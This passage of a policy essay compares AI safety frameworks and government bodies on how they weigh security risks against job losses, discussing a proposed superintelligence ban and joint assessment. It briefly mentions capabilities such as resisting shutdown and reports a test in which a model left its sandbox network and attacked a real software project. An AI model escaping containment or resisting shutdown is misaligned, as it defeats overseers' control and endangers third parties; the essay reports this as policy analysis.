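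Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control, but none of its thresholds concern workers. If a model reaches a critical level in one of the areas covered, Google won't release it until a review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The reviewers may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards.

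| Document | Security risks covered | Economic effects covered | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Jobs, wages and inequality | Focus on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Economic security and concentrated power, as examples to consider; job loss not named | Risks must be specific to the most capable models, affect the EU market and spread at scale |
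| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | None that can delay a model | Focus on catastrophic risks; other policies and research cover the rest |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI | Very large economic damage, if it results from a tracked capability | Harm must be severe, new, measurable, plausible, and immediate or irremediable |
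| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | None that can delay a model | Focus on severe risks; wider company practices cover the rest |

The companies also disagree about which security risks belong in a framework. Google includes manipulation, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its limits on political campaigning. A risk removed from the framework may still receive attention, but it no longer has a threshold that can stop a release.

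Two of the frameworks treat economic effects mainly as a reason to go ahead. Google considers the harm to innovation when it decides how strongly to protect a model against theft. Anthropic promises to explain in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Neither company commits to subtracting displaced workers' losses from those benefits.

All three companies do monitor the automation of one occupation, their own researchers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google's highest threshold is similar. The companies worry that automated research could make AI improve too fast to control, not that researchers could lose their jobs. But they could apply the same kind of test to accountants or translators and publish the results to warn governments.

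### Separate offices in London and Washington

Britain has separate bodies for security risks and economic effects. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it to emphasise national security and crime. In January 2026 the same department announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effects on jobs and advise on policy.

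Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. The institute has influence because companies give it access and take its findings seriously. It has also helped with economic analysis by providing part of the secretariat for Bengio and colleagues' report, which includes a chapter on labour.

In the United States, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force has 120 days to report on AI's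 risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns about hacks and other incidents.

This remit is wide enough to include employment, especially as Trump also asked the force to "improve the lives of all Americans". Bessent could raise economic questions, but none of the officials named in these reports comes from the Department of Labor. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but doesn't list trade unions. In Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton stresses the danger of not being first, which fits the administration's view that leadership is a form of security.

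The Department of Labor remains mainly responsible for jobs. The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for a research hub there to study AI's effects on workers. The same plan assigned the testing of models for national security risks to a centre in the Department of Commerce.

The American arrangement concentrates more power, because the force reports to the president and his chief of staff. The British one makes responsibility for jobs more visible. Neither gives anyone a clear duty to act when a security decision affects employment, or when job losses begin to affect security.

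### The companies' economic programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI also study the economy, but separately from their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Economic Index, launched in February 2025, uses anonymised conversations to track what tasks people use Claude for. Its Economic Futures Program funds outside research, and its June 2026 proposals set out measures for governments to expand as unemployment rises.

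In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The company's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a public wealth fund, less reliance on taxing wages, and trials of a shorter working week. The paper also discussed how to contain dangerous models, so OpenAI is willing to consider economic effects and security risks together when it advises governments.

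OpenAI treats security risks and economic effects separately when it decides what to release. If a model scores high on a hacking test, the company may have to add safeguards or stop development. A high score on GDPval, which tests models on professional work tasks, triggers no such requirement and helps sales. AI companies make commitments about their own conduct on security, but on the economy they mostly recommend what governments should do.

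Some of this difference is justified. A company can change how its model responds to a terrorist, but it can't raise taxes or pay unemployment benefits. Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is also stronger for jobs than for weapons. If one company refused to sell software that replaced bookkeepers, its rivals would sell it, and the bookkeepers would be no better off.

AI companies could help governments manage the economic effects by giving them early notice of which occupations a new model can automate, or by contributing to retraining in proportion to their sales. These steps would cost far less than withholding a model, and a government could require them of every developer so that no company would lose customers by acting first.

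### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go much further than any of these policies. The bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

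The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the proposed ban as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. The sponsors thus combine the economic and security concerns, treating concentrated wealth as a cause of the security risk because it lets a few owners make decisions that endanger everybody.

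The remedies concern only security, and the summary doesn't mention jobs, wages or the distribution of wealth. The new agency would look for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal. The owners would keep their fortunes, and once the pause ended they could sell any model that passed the review.

The ban could still protect many jobs because of how its sponsors define superintelligence. The term covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. An AI that could do most office work would fit the second description, so nobody would be allowed to sell it, even if testers had found it harmless. The ban would not cover narrower systems, so a model that could only translate might replace every translator in the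 country.

Sanders had already linked AI safety to investment in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that people with very different worries oppose data centres, including Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, but describes support for a ban on superintelligent AI as unclear.

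### A safe model that displaces workers

Suppose a company develops a model that does nearly all the bookkeeping for small businesses. It refuses to help with weapons or hacking, and it never resists its operators. Over three years, 300,000 bookkeepers lose their jobs.

None of the three company frameworks would delay this model. The EU's Code would require the company to consider economic security, but the company could reasonably decide that the job losses were too gradual to count as a systemic risk. The UK AI Security Institute would find nothing alarming. The Future of Work Unit would probably see the effect in employment data months later. The company and the government bodies could all do their jobs properly without anyone having prepared for bookkeepers to lose work.

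Labour law places some duties on employers. Large American companies generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a British employer planning 100 or more redundancies must begin consultation at least 45 days before the first. Most of the bookkeepers in the example work for businesses too small for these rules to apply. The rules also place no duty on the developer of the model, and they don't cover companies' decisions to stop hiring, which account for most of the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers.

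It would be hard to hold the developer responsible. If six companies released ten bookkeeping models in those three years, nobody could say which one had led to a particular person losing her job. A regulator would also find it hard to predict the losses before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that even tests on realistic work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages.

Government therefore has to take responsibility, and it would help to decide in advance which department must act and when. Anthropic's proposals use the unemployment rate as a trigger, but a national rate could miss this case because 300,000 people are less than 0.2% of a workforce of 170 million. A trigger based on employment in each occupation would detect the problem much sooner.

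### The case for specialised bodies

Security testing requires rare skills and sometimes secret information. In the British hacking exercise of July 2026, for example, the testers had to build a realistic network, recognise when Claude Mythos 5 had left it and attacked a real software project, and replay the episode to find out why.

Staff are also scarce. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted Brussels' AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised Britain's institute for seeking out leading researchers, hiring them quickly and paying them unusually well by government standards. If the Brussels unit also had to forecast unemployment in 27 countries, it would have fewer people to check for biological weapons risks.

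A specialised body can also resist pressure to overlook a danger for the sake of growth. In 1974 the US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because it had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Clayton's force faces a similar conflict, since it has to both keep the United States ahead in AI and review the risks. If a safety problem threatened that lead, its members would have to choose between the two duties.

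### The case for joint assessment

When separate bodies handle security and economic effects, they can miss cheaper ways to achieve the same safety. Suppose a security agency could reduce a new model's risk to an acceptable level either by delaying it for six months, which would cost the economy $10 billion, or by checking the identity of everybody who uses its hacking features, which would cost $1 billion. An agency that looks only at the remaining risk has no reason to prefer the identity checks, and might even favour the delay because it is easier to enforce.

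The same evidence is often useful for studying both security risks and economic effects. Bengio and colleagues' report is the best recent example, because they could follow one capability through several chapters. They say that AI agents' ability to work for long periods without supervision is relevant to loss of control, and they also expect it to speed up labour market disruption. Two separate teams might each have tested for this ability without comparing results.

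Two bodies can assess a model jointly and still make their own decisions. Before a model's release, the UK AI Security Institute could tell the Future of Work Unit how long the model can work unaided and in which fields. The unit could then warn colleges and job centres while the institute concentrated on weapons and hacking. The unit could in turn tell the institute which hospitals, banks and public offices were replacing staff with a particular company's models, since a flaw in those models would do the most damage there. Some of this information would be commercially sensitive, so the two bodies would need a legal basis for sharing it and rules to keep it confidential.
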